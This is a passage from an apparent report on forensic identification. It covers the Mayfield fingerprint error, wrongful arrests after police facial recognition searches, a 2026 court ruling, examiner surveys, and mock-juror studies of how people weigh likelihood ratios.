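- **Differences explained away:** The upper left part of the latent print did not fit Mayfield's finger. The examiners attributed it to a separate touch, without adequate evidence for one.
- **A weak second look:** The verifier knew that a colleague had already made an identification. After the Spanish report, the laboratory did not properly re-examine its own work.

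The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they first identified him. They later learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case, and the Inspector General thought this had probably made them less willing to reconsider.

The examiners passed over three candidates whom the program had ranked above Mayfield, so a high rank does not explain their error. Hiding the scores and shuffling the list probably would not have helped. Recording the features of the latent print before looking at any candidate would have exposed the features that the examiners added later, and a verifier who did not know the first conclusion might have disagreed. Moses was outside the FBI, but he knew what its examiners had concluded, so his agreement was not a blind check either.

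### Wrongful arrests after face searches

By April 2026, civil liberties lawyers had counted fourteen people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face search, according to Yu and Wessler in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. In most of the cases that follow, there is no sign that a trained facial examiner compared the images.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. After a face search produced her name, a Fargo detective looked at her driving licence and social media photographs and wrote that she appeared to be the suspect, judging by her face, build and hair. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota, and bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Press accounts describe no comparison by a facial examiner.

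Christopher Gatlin spent more than 16 months in jail, charged with assaulting a security guard on a railway platform near St Louis in 2020. Video of the assault showed a suspect wearing a hood and a medical mask. A face search returned Gatlin, and detectives then put his picture in a photo lineup for the guard, who had suffered a brain injury. The Washington Post investigated the case and reported that police video showed a detective steering the guard towards Gatlin's picture. Its account does not mention a facial examiner. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024.

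Even a properly run lineup is weak corroboration after a face search, because the search selects someone who looks like the offender. Suppose, with invented figures, that a witness picks the offender from a lineup 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. The witness's choice then has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 6. If the innocent suspect is a look-alike whom the witness picks 40% of the time, the LR is only 1.5. A detective who treats the search and the lineup as independent evidence counts much of the same resemblance twice.

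Alain Vizcay Osorio lived in Nebraska when police in Florence, Kentucky, suspected him of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank there in August 2024. His lawsuit alleges that the detective on the case, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports the allegation that the software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio and the Facebook profile of another man, who looked very different. At least one of those results had to be wrong. The suit says that Kilmer, who in that account was the only person to compare the faces, chose Osorio and made no further enquiries to confirm the match.

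| Person arrested | Who compared the images | Did a trained examiner take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Brandon Mayfield (fingerprint) | Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert | Yes, four |
| Angela Lipps (face) | A detective | None reported |
| Christopher Gatlin (face) | Detectives and the injured victim | None reported |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio (face) | A detective, according to the lawsuit | None, on the lawsuit's account |

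Other cases are similar. Police in three Maryland counties accused Kimberlee Williams, of Oklahoma, of impersonating bank customers in a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026). The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union for Robert Dillon, says that an algorithm flagged him as a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state. Local news reports gave the score as a "93% match", which, as the earlier worked example showed, does not mean a 93% chance of guilt.

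A police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested a man named Killinger after a face match. The officer later testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had none, according to Killinger's court filing, as reported in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He accepted full responsibility and said the arrest should never have happened.

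Training alone would not have prevented all of these arrests. After a theft from a Detroit shop in 2018, an image examiner for the Michigan state police searched a poor-quality still and received more than 200 candidates. The New York Times reported that Robert Williams was ninth on the list and that the examiner judged him the best match. The examiner reported the match only as an investigative lead, but Detroit police arrested Williams in 2020 after a security contractor who had not seen the theft picked him from a lineup. As in Mayfield's case, an examiner chose a candidate ranked well below the top, so the error did not come from deferring to the highest score.

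### What the court decided in Osorio's case

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal district court for eastern Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relies on Reuters, quotes the judge as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

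At this stage, the judge asks whether the claims would describe a violation of the law if they were true. Meredith therefore did not decide whether Kilmer had done what Osorio alleges, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith also refused him, for now, qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Kilmer may be able to raise it again once there is evidence about what he did.

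Judge Meredith also wrote that there was "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have obtained the arrest warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge, or anyone else who reads a match result second-hand, cannot tell from "the suspect has been identified as Osorio" that a program picked him from a large database, that it also returned someone else, or that nobody looked for other evidence.

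The decision still lets police use a face match as a lead. It does not settle how much corroboration they need, and it does not require a trained examiner. It comes from a trial court, whose rulings do not bind other courts. According to the complaint, Florence's police policy already treated a match as only a lead, so a written rule had not been enough. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

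### Errors that nobody counts

Cases like these are good evidence of how checks fail, because lawsuits and inquiries bring out emails, testimony and notes that an experiment never would, but they cannot show how often it happens. Fourteen known wrongful arrests would be a much higher rate in 10,000 American searches than in ten million, and the United States has no national count of searches.

The number of errors is also unknown. Several of the people in these cases lived hundreds of miles from the crime and could prove they were at home. An innocent man who lives three streets away and spent the evening alone has no such proof, and he may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. The known cases may therefore overrepresent look-alikes who live far from the crime. The error in Mayfield's case came to light only because another police force traced the print to Daoud. If Daoud's prints had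 not been available, four experts would still have agreed that the print was Mayfield's.

Successful checks are even harder to trace. When an operator rejects every candidate, or a detective drops a lead because the suspect was abroad, there is no lawsuit and often no record. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. Reviewers in Scotland may reject most of the candidates the software returns, or the software may often return nobody. The 74% for the UK counts searches that returned a possible match, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

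The Washington Post obtained detailed records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after face matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The figure counts departments that broke the usual rule against such arrests at least once. Some of the people arrested may have been guilty, and departments that keep good records may also be more careful than the rest.

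A random sample of searches would be a better guide to how often police pursue innocent people than a list of scandals. Inspectors could follow each sampled search to its outcome, have an independent examiner compare the images blind, and check alibis. Even if they followed 3,000 searches that had returned someone and found that police had pursued no innocent people, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, police would pursue about 216 innocent people a year across Britain's 216,000 such searches. Forces could also insert images of volunteers they know are not in the database, much as the Houston laboratory inserts fake fingerprint cases.

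### The police case for face searches

Police claim speed as the main benefit. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) reports that retrospective searches can identify someone in minutes instead of about 14 days. The *Summary* adds that they can help identify missing people and the dead, for whom other methods may not work. In Scotland, the Biometrics Commissioner's review found that face matching had made some contribution to investigations of online child sexual abuse and to the wellbeing of the staff who do this work. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the technology with helping police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

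Those are real benefits if the names are right, but the reduction from 14 days to a few minutes covers only the time taken to find a name, not the time needed to check it. Arrests alone are also a poor measure of accuracy, since everyone in the table above was arrested too. The share of leads that ended in a conviction supported by other evidence would be more informative.

Police also cite very low error rates from live systems. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces and reported one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. Bot Mutiny reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts. A civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated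 the error rate.

Nine errors amount to one for every 153,000 faces scanned, but most passers-by never trigger an alert. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong. If each of the 122 arrests followed a separate correct alert, that share was at most 9 out of 131, or about 7%. Live systems compare faces with a watchlist much smaller than the national database, so neither figure applies to a retrospective search of 19 million images.

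A stronger argument for the technology is that the alternatives are also fallible. Before face searches, police circulated stills among officers or showed them on television, and they continue to do so. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, ordinary people judged only about three-quarters of difficult face pairs correctly, and nobody logs every mistaken tip from the public. A program that finds the right person more often could reduce wrongful arrests overall, provided that detectives treat its results as sceptically as an anonymous phone call. The inspectors found that some investigators took the results for evidence, which suggests that detectives do not always do this.

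Earlier, in 2025, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to search the available databases before closing any investigation (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, 2025). This could solve crimes that police would otherwise abandon. But an investigation that is about to close usually has little other evidence, so the prior odds that anyone the search returns is the offender are low, and the detective has few ways to confirm the match. Forces that follow both pieces of advice will have to close some of these cases even when the search has returned a possible match.

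## Surveys and comprehension tests with examiners, lawyers and jurors

Examiners, lawyers, judges and jurors can misread a match result, just as detectives can. A likelihood ratio (LR) of 2,000 helps a court only if the examiner states it correctly, the lawyers and judge let the jury hear what it depends on, and the jurors give it roughly the right weight. Researchers have surveyed examiners, interviewed lawyers and judges, and run experiments with mock jurors, people who play the part of a juror.

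### Why many fingerprint examiners resist probabilities

Swofford, Cole and King (2021), in *Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many*, report a survey from 2018. They emailed about 1,700 members of the International Association for Identification and received 301 completed forms. The examiners had 16.5 years of experience on average, and 84% had testified in court.

Researchers asked examiners for the wording they used to associate two prints, and 247 supplied it. The researchers classed 98% of these statements as categorical, meaning that they named a source and either gave no probability of a different source or encouraged the reader to disregard that possibility. Thirty of the 247 examiners believed they already reported in terms of probability, but 26 of those 30 had supplied categorical statements.

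Of those who gave a view, 58% thought a shift to probabilistic language was the wrong direction for their field, and 32% thought it was the right one. They also said whether they agreed with each of several possible objections.

| Objection | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Defence lawyers would use the language to create reasonable doubt | 79% |
| Judges or jurors would not understand it | 79% |
| Investigators would not know how to interpret it | 69% |
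| A probabilistic conclusion is too weak | 48% |
| "I do not understand probabilities well enough to testify" | 44% |
| Wrong associations would increase significantly | 28% |
| My professional certification would be at risk | 15% |

From 1979 to 2010, the association officially opposed testimony about "possible, probable, or likely" identifications and threatened to revoke the certification of members who gave it.

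The most common objections concern how other people would react to the statement, not its accuracy. Swofford and colleagues suspect that examiners who cite "jury confusion" sometimes mean that jurors would give the evidence less weight than the examiners think it deserves. Some examiners saw no uncertainty to report, including one who wrote of identifications that "it's 100% or I wouldn't call it a ident".

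Of the 154 opponents, 26 raised an objection that is harder to dismiss, writing that statistical models for fingerprints were not ready. Cole and Sola (2025), in *First impressions matter*, reach a related conclusion from interviews with experts. Examiners would need a robust model with usable software, which requires large data sets, a market, early adopters and training. An examiner who accepts the principle may therefore still have no suitable program.

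The fear that LRs would lead to more wrong associations also has some logic. Under the categorical system, examiners discard comparisons that fall short of an identification. With LRs they could report these weaker comparisons, and a jury that mistook an LR of 20 for an identification might convict the wrong person.

Only about 18% of the people invited completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. About a third of the examiners who report categorical conclusions gave answers favourable to probabilities, so some may be following their laboratory's policy rather than their own preference.

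### How well examiners interpret strength of evidence

The survey asked examiners to describe probabilistic reporting, which came close to testing whether they understood likelihood ratios. Among the 177 who said they reported categorically, the researchers counted nine who described the likelihood ratio correctly and 13 who described it as the probability that the suspect left the print, which is the prosecutor's fallacy.

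The count of nine correct answers may be too high. One answer that the researchers present as correct says that the LR compares how likely prints with so many common features are to come from the same source and from different sources, which, read literally, describes the posterior odds. Most examiners did not mention LRs at all, so these counts are not an error rate for the profession.

Other studies compare examiners' judgements with data. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* includes an example in which most face examiners chose "strong support" for a common source when the calculated LR was about 27. The paper gives 10,000 as the bottom of the European range for "strong", while Morrison and colleagues give 1,000 in their review of how to present LRs. By either threshold, the examiners' wording was much stronger than the calculated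 LR supported.

Numbers based on judgement can be wrong too. Morrison and colleagues cite a test in which handwriting experts estimated how common certain features were. The experts' estimates differed from the frequencies in sample data by an average of 20 percentage points. If an expert thinks 5% of people write a letter in a certain way and the true figure is 25%, the LR for that feature could be five times too large.

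Many examiners are also unsure how often mistakes occur in their own field. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners, 43 of whom worked with pattern evidence such as fingerprints. Estimates of the false positive rate for pattern evidence ranged from "impossible" to one in two. When asked, 79% of the examiners could not give a source for their estimates, and only 12 could point to a specific article or study.

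### What lawyers, judges and laboratory managers want

Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, interviewed 15 Americans in late 2021: three laboratory managers, three prosecutors, three defence lawyers, three current or former judges, and three academics. All had been active in debates about forensic policy or practice. The table summarises the main tendency in each group.

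| Group | From an algorithm | From the expert | Is access to the source code necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory managers | Validation, and support for the examiner rather than a replacement | An opinion together with any number | Two said no; one put more weight on seeing how the program works |
| Prosecutors | Results that a jury can follow | A clear opinion, such as "identification", in plain language | No, but they would support disclosure under a confidentiality order |
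| Defence lawyers | Openness, independent oversight and a copy to test | Conclusions based on data, with their limits and error rates | Yes |
| Judges | Openness and known limits | The reasons for the opinion and its error rate | Yes |
| Scholars | Tests that find the conditions in which it fails | Claims no stronger than the science supports | Helpful, but not essential |

All five groups saw possible benefits in algorithms, including more consistent results and a better measure of the strength of evidence. But one prosecutor opposed using them for fingerprints and similar evidence because they would complicate testimony. Many interviewees were warier of programs based on machine learning, whose workings even the developers may not understand. The laboratory managers would accept such programs after adequate validation, but one scholar opposed any use of them in court and doubted that anyone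 could test them thoroughly enough.

The groups agreed that experts should not attach numbers to an opinion without data, and that they should state the limits of their findings. They disagreed about who was to blame when experts did not state those limits. Laboratory managers said that lawyers and courts often gave experts no chance to explain. One defence lawyer said that in more than 20 years of litigation, no examiner had taken the duty to state limits seriously. A judge suggested putting the limits in the written report, so that both sides have them before the trial.

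Defence lawyers, judges and most of the scholars wanted an independent body to oversee forensic methods. Laboratory managers preferred guidance and case-by-case decisions in court, while prosecutors were divided about whether courts could oversee the methods adequately. One judge thought they could not, observing that challenges to expert evidence often succeed in civil cases but almost never in criminal ones. The judge attributed this partly to judges' fear of looking soft on crime in elections and partly to the number of judges who used to be prosecutors.

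The prosecutors said they would defer to scientists on what was valid. But when the interviewer asked about a 2016 report by presidential science advisers that criticised several forensic methods, they questioned its credibility. Two of the defence lawyers preferred that examiners report an association together with error rates from black-box studies, rather than probabilities, because they doubted that there was enough data to support probabilities for fingerprints.

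One judge would let a fingerprint examiner say only that a common source was "more likely than not". This is a stronger claim than it sounds, because it is about the posterior odds, which were only about 1 to 500 after the search of a million people in the earlier example.

The interviews mainly concerned evidence for court. Some participants thought algorithms used only for leads carried less risk, but defence lawyers wanted the same standards for leads as for court evidence, because leads eventually influence trials. The wrongful arrests after face searches support the defence lawyers' position, since people such as Angela Lipps spent months in jail without a trial.

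Three people cannot represent all American judges or prosecutors, and Swofford and Champod warn against generalising. Participants also had to speculate about algorithms in general. Swofford conducted the interviews and was the main developer of FRStat, so a neutral interviewer might have heard somewhat different answers. One prosecutor complained to him that "people like you" were trying to appease defence lawyers.

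### Measuring what jurors understand

Asking jurors whether they understood an LR would reveal little, so researchers usually measure how it changed their beliefs. Suppose a mock juror thinks before the expert testifies that there is a 20% chance that the defendant left the print, and afterwards thinks there is a 60% chance. The odds have gone from 1 to 4 to 3 to 2, which is a sixfold increase. Morrison and colleagues call this the effective likelihood ratio:

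effective LR = posterior odds ÷ prior odds

If the expert reported a likelihood ratio of 2,000, the juror gave it only a tiny fraction of the weight it should have had. Under Bayes' rule, it would have raised the odds to 500 to 1, a probability of 99.8%.

Researchers look in particular for sensitivity, orthodoxy and coherence. People are sensitive if they give more weight to a larger LR, and orthodox if their effective LR is close to the one the expert reported. They are coherent if they avoid logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy, which researchers may suspect when someone's posterior odds equal the reported LR regardless of their prior odds.

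These errors can push members of the same jury in opposite directions. In the earlier example with prior odds of 1 to 100, the correct probability was 95%. A juror with an effective LR of 10 would arrive at about 9%, while one who commits the prosecutor's fallacy would arrive at 99.95%.

The response scale also limits what an experiment can detect. If people answer in whole percentages between 1 and 99, the largest possible effective LR is 9,801, which requires moving from 1% to 99%. Someone who hears an LR of a million cannot report a change that large on this scale. Some experiments avoid the limit by asking for odds.

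### Large LRs

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which people received numerical likelihood ratios (LRs). Some of these experiments also used words such as "strong support", or a random-match probability, which is the chance that an item from a random source would match. Four of them show how people responded to LRs of different sizes.

| Experiment | LRs presented | Result |
|---|---|---|
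| Martire and colleagues, 2013 | 4.5, 450 and 495,000 | People gave more weight to 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450 |
| Thompson and Newman, 2015 | 100 and 1 million | People gave more weight to the larger LR for DNA, but not always for shoe prints |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020 | 5,500 and 5.5 million | No clear difference |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023 | 5, 55, 550, 5,500 and 550,000 | The lowest two had about the same effect, and so did the highest three, but the highest three had more effect than the lowest two |

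Most experiments found that people gave more weight to the larger of two likelihood ratios (LRs). Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may distinguish only two levels of LR, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. Most experiments tested one LR on each side of that boundary, so they would have found a difference even if people distinguish only two levels.

If this is right, a jury would respond to an LR of 2,000 much as it would to the 200,000 that results from double counting. The explanation is tentative, because it rests on a comparison of experiments with different people and cases, and because in 1996 Koehler found no difference between 100 and 1,000. People can also rank large values when they see them together. In a 2018 experiment by Thompson and colleagues, most could tell which of two was stronger, although 18% of those who compared random-match probabilities thought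 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million. A real juror usually hears only one such number, so has nothing to compare it with.

People also gave most LRs far less weight than Bayes' rule requires. An LR of a million often produced a median effective LR below 10. In a 2021 experiment by Bali and colleagues, an LR of 100 produced a median effective LR below 10 whether people received it as an LR, as a random-match probability or in words.

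In Thompson and Newman's study, people's answers about DNA evidence were much closer to Bayes' rule when they ticked one of 17 levels, from "impossible" to "certain" with steps such as "1 chance in 1 million", than when they supplied odds themselves. The scale may have helped them express what they believed. But Morrison and colleagues suspect that people chose a position near the top without much regard for its number, and might have ticked the same box if the number had been a billion.

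In the same experiment, people gave an identical LR more weight for DNA than for shoe prints. This may not violate Bayes' rule, because a juror may sensibly doubt the expert's number. If only one person in a million would match by chance, but the laboratory mixes up samples and wrongly reports a match in one case in 1,000, a reported match has an LR of only about 1,000. Some jurors who fail the orthodoxy test may be allowing for such errors. But this cannot easily explain an effective LR below 10, which would require the laboratory to report false matches more than 10% of the time.

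### Weak evidence that counts for the other side

An LR of 4.5 slightly supports the prosecution, so it should slightly raise a juror's estimate of the probability of guilt. Martire and colleagues found that describing the support as "weak or limited" could lower the estimate instead, which researchers call the weak evidence effect. For example, a mock juror who goes from 40% to 30% after hearing the expert has treated the evidence as if its LR were about 0.64, which would favour the defence.

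According to the review, the effect occurred in both of Martire and colleagues' 2013 experiments and again in 2014. It occurred when slight support for the prosecution was described in words, but the review does not report it for the corresponding numbers, 4.5 and 5.5. In 2014 it also occurred when people saw a cross just to the right of the middle of a line running from one hypothesis to the other. Perhaps people expect a prosecution expert to present strong evidence and take "weak" as an admission that the case is poor.

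If a laboratory reported a low LR, such as 3, as "weak support" instead of reporting an examiner's identification, some jurors might count it in the defendant's favour. Giving the number might avoid this, and so might wording such as "slightly more probable if the prints share a source". But none of the 17 papers tested wording that compares the probability of the findings in this way.

### Looking for a better format

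Morrison and colleagues conclude that past research does not show which format is best. No format consistently brought people's judgments closer to Bayes' rule. Adding the full scale of verbal categories did not solve the problem in Martire and colleagues' 2014 experiment. A 2016 experiment by Bayer and colleagues had more promising results with such a scale, but they are hard to interpret because participants gave their beliefs before and after the evidence on scales that did not correspond.

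Graphics haven't been tested enough to rule them out. In *Visual Decision Aids*, Ribeiro, Likwornik and Chin cite a large body of medical research suggesting that visual aids help people understand statistics. The line in Martire and colleagues' experiment was a poor test of this idea because it had labels at the ends and the middle but no numbers.

The format of a conclusion may matter less when people receive more of the evidence. According to *Current state*, Bali and Martire gave people an entire expert report and found no significant difference in how much weight they gave it, whether it used an LR, a random-match probability, a verbal expression or a categorical conclusion. *Current state* takes this as a reason to use LRs, since they did no worse than simpler wording. But people can give two statements equal weight while misunderstanding both.

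*Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* describes an experiment in which people gave a fingerprint more weight when the examiner said he believed or knew that the defendant had left it than when he offered a weaker conclusion that was easier to justify scientifically. Very strong language made no further difference. This partly supports the examiners who fear that cautious wording will reduce the weight jurors give their evidence. But the reduction is an error only if the greater weight was right, and jurors gave that weight to the statement with less scientific justification.

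Defenders of the LR reply that its difficulty does not justify replacing it with an unsound statement. Cuellar recommends LRs despite the trouble people have with them, because they leave the prior odds to the judge or jury. On this view, the expert should explain the LR and warn against the prosecutor's fallacy.

Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, tested this advice with video testimony. The expert reported a likelihood ratio (LR) of 30 or 3,000, and some people also heard an explanation of what it meant. People gave more weight to the larger LR, but most still gave it too little weight.

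Many participants had prior odds of 1 to 1. For them, Bayes' rule and the prosecutor's fallacy give the same answer, so a correct answer does not prove understanding. Setting aside those correct answers, 7 of 232 people who heard the explanation (3%) had an effective LR equal to the one reported, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it (0.7%). Answers consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy were no less common among those who heard the explanation. The researchers found no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding.

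This result weakens the case for explaining, although the study tested only one explanation. A lawyer can ask an expert to work through an example, and an expert can give the jury a table of the posterior odds that an LR of 2,000 produces from several different prior odds. In experiments by Nance and Morris in 2002 and 2005, such charts did not bring average answers into line with Bayes' rule either.

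Another possibility is to tell jurors how often examiners have been right and wrong in tests, as some of the defence lawyers wanted. Some experimental evidence supports this. People who received such records made better-calibrated judgements than people who received LRs, though giving people both did not improve understanding.

### An algorithm's number beside an examiner's opinion

The laboratory managers in the interviews wanted experts to give their own opinion along with the algorithm's number. Jurors would then not have to interpret the LR alone, but they might count the same ridges twice unless the expert explained that the opinion and the number overlap.

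In 2013, Langenburg and colleagues presented a fingerprint LR of 250,000 to a mock jury and spectators. They also gave the random-match probability and the expected number of people sharing the features, such as 21 among Minnesota's 5.3 million residents. Such a count could help counter the prosecutor's fallacy by showing jurors that other people might fit. But everyone received all three forms together and chose their answers from verbal statements, so the study cannot show which form helped or what the effective LR was.

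The experiments in the review varied the size and wording of the evidence, so they do not show whether jurors trust a program more than an examiner, or which they believe when the two disagree. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, labels from computers and from people had similar effects, but the volunteers could judge the faces for themselves, which a juror can hardly do with a DNA mixture. None of the experiments in the review tested a raw score such as the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case.

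### From mock jurors to juries

Most of these experiments gave people a short written account of an imaginary case, whereas a real juror hears witnesses over days, sees the expert cross-examined and knows that someone may go to prison. One judge whom Swofford and Champod interviewed, who had presided over more than 300 jury trials, said that jurors almost always gave good reasons for their verdicts, but this does not show that they understood a number in the evidence. Hans, in *Juries Judging Science*, counts statistics and probability estimates among the kinds of evidence that jurors find most challenging.

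Averages also hide how much people differ. In Bali and colleagues' experiment, effective LRs for the same evidence varied widely from person to person. Some other experiments took the prior odds from one group and the posterior odds from another. Morrison and colleagues consider this questionable because it doesn't measure how any individual's odds changed.

Jurors also reach a verdict together, whereas these experiments measured what individuals believed. Discussion could correct a mistake if one juror understands the LR and persuades the rest, or spread it if the most confident juror has committed the prosecutor's fallacy. *Individual versus group decision making* describes an experiment in which cross-examination made mock jurors better at telling strong scientific evidence from weak, partly because it made their deliberations more productive. The paper suggests that some earlier studies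 found no benefit from cross-examination because they left out deliberation. Studies without deliberation could likewise miss a benefit from explaining an LR. Testing that would require many juries, since each produces only one verdict.
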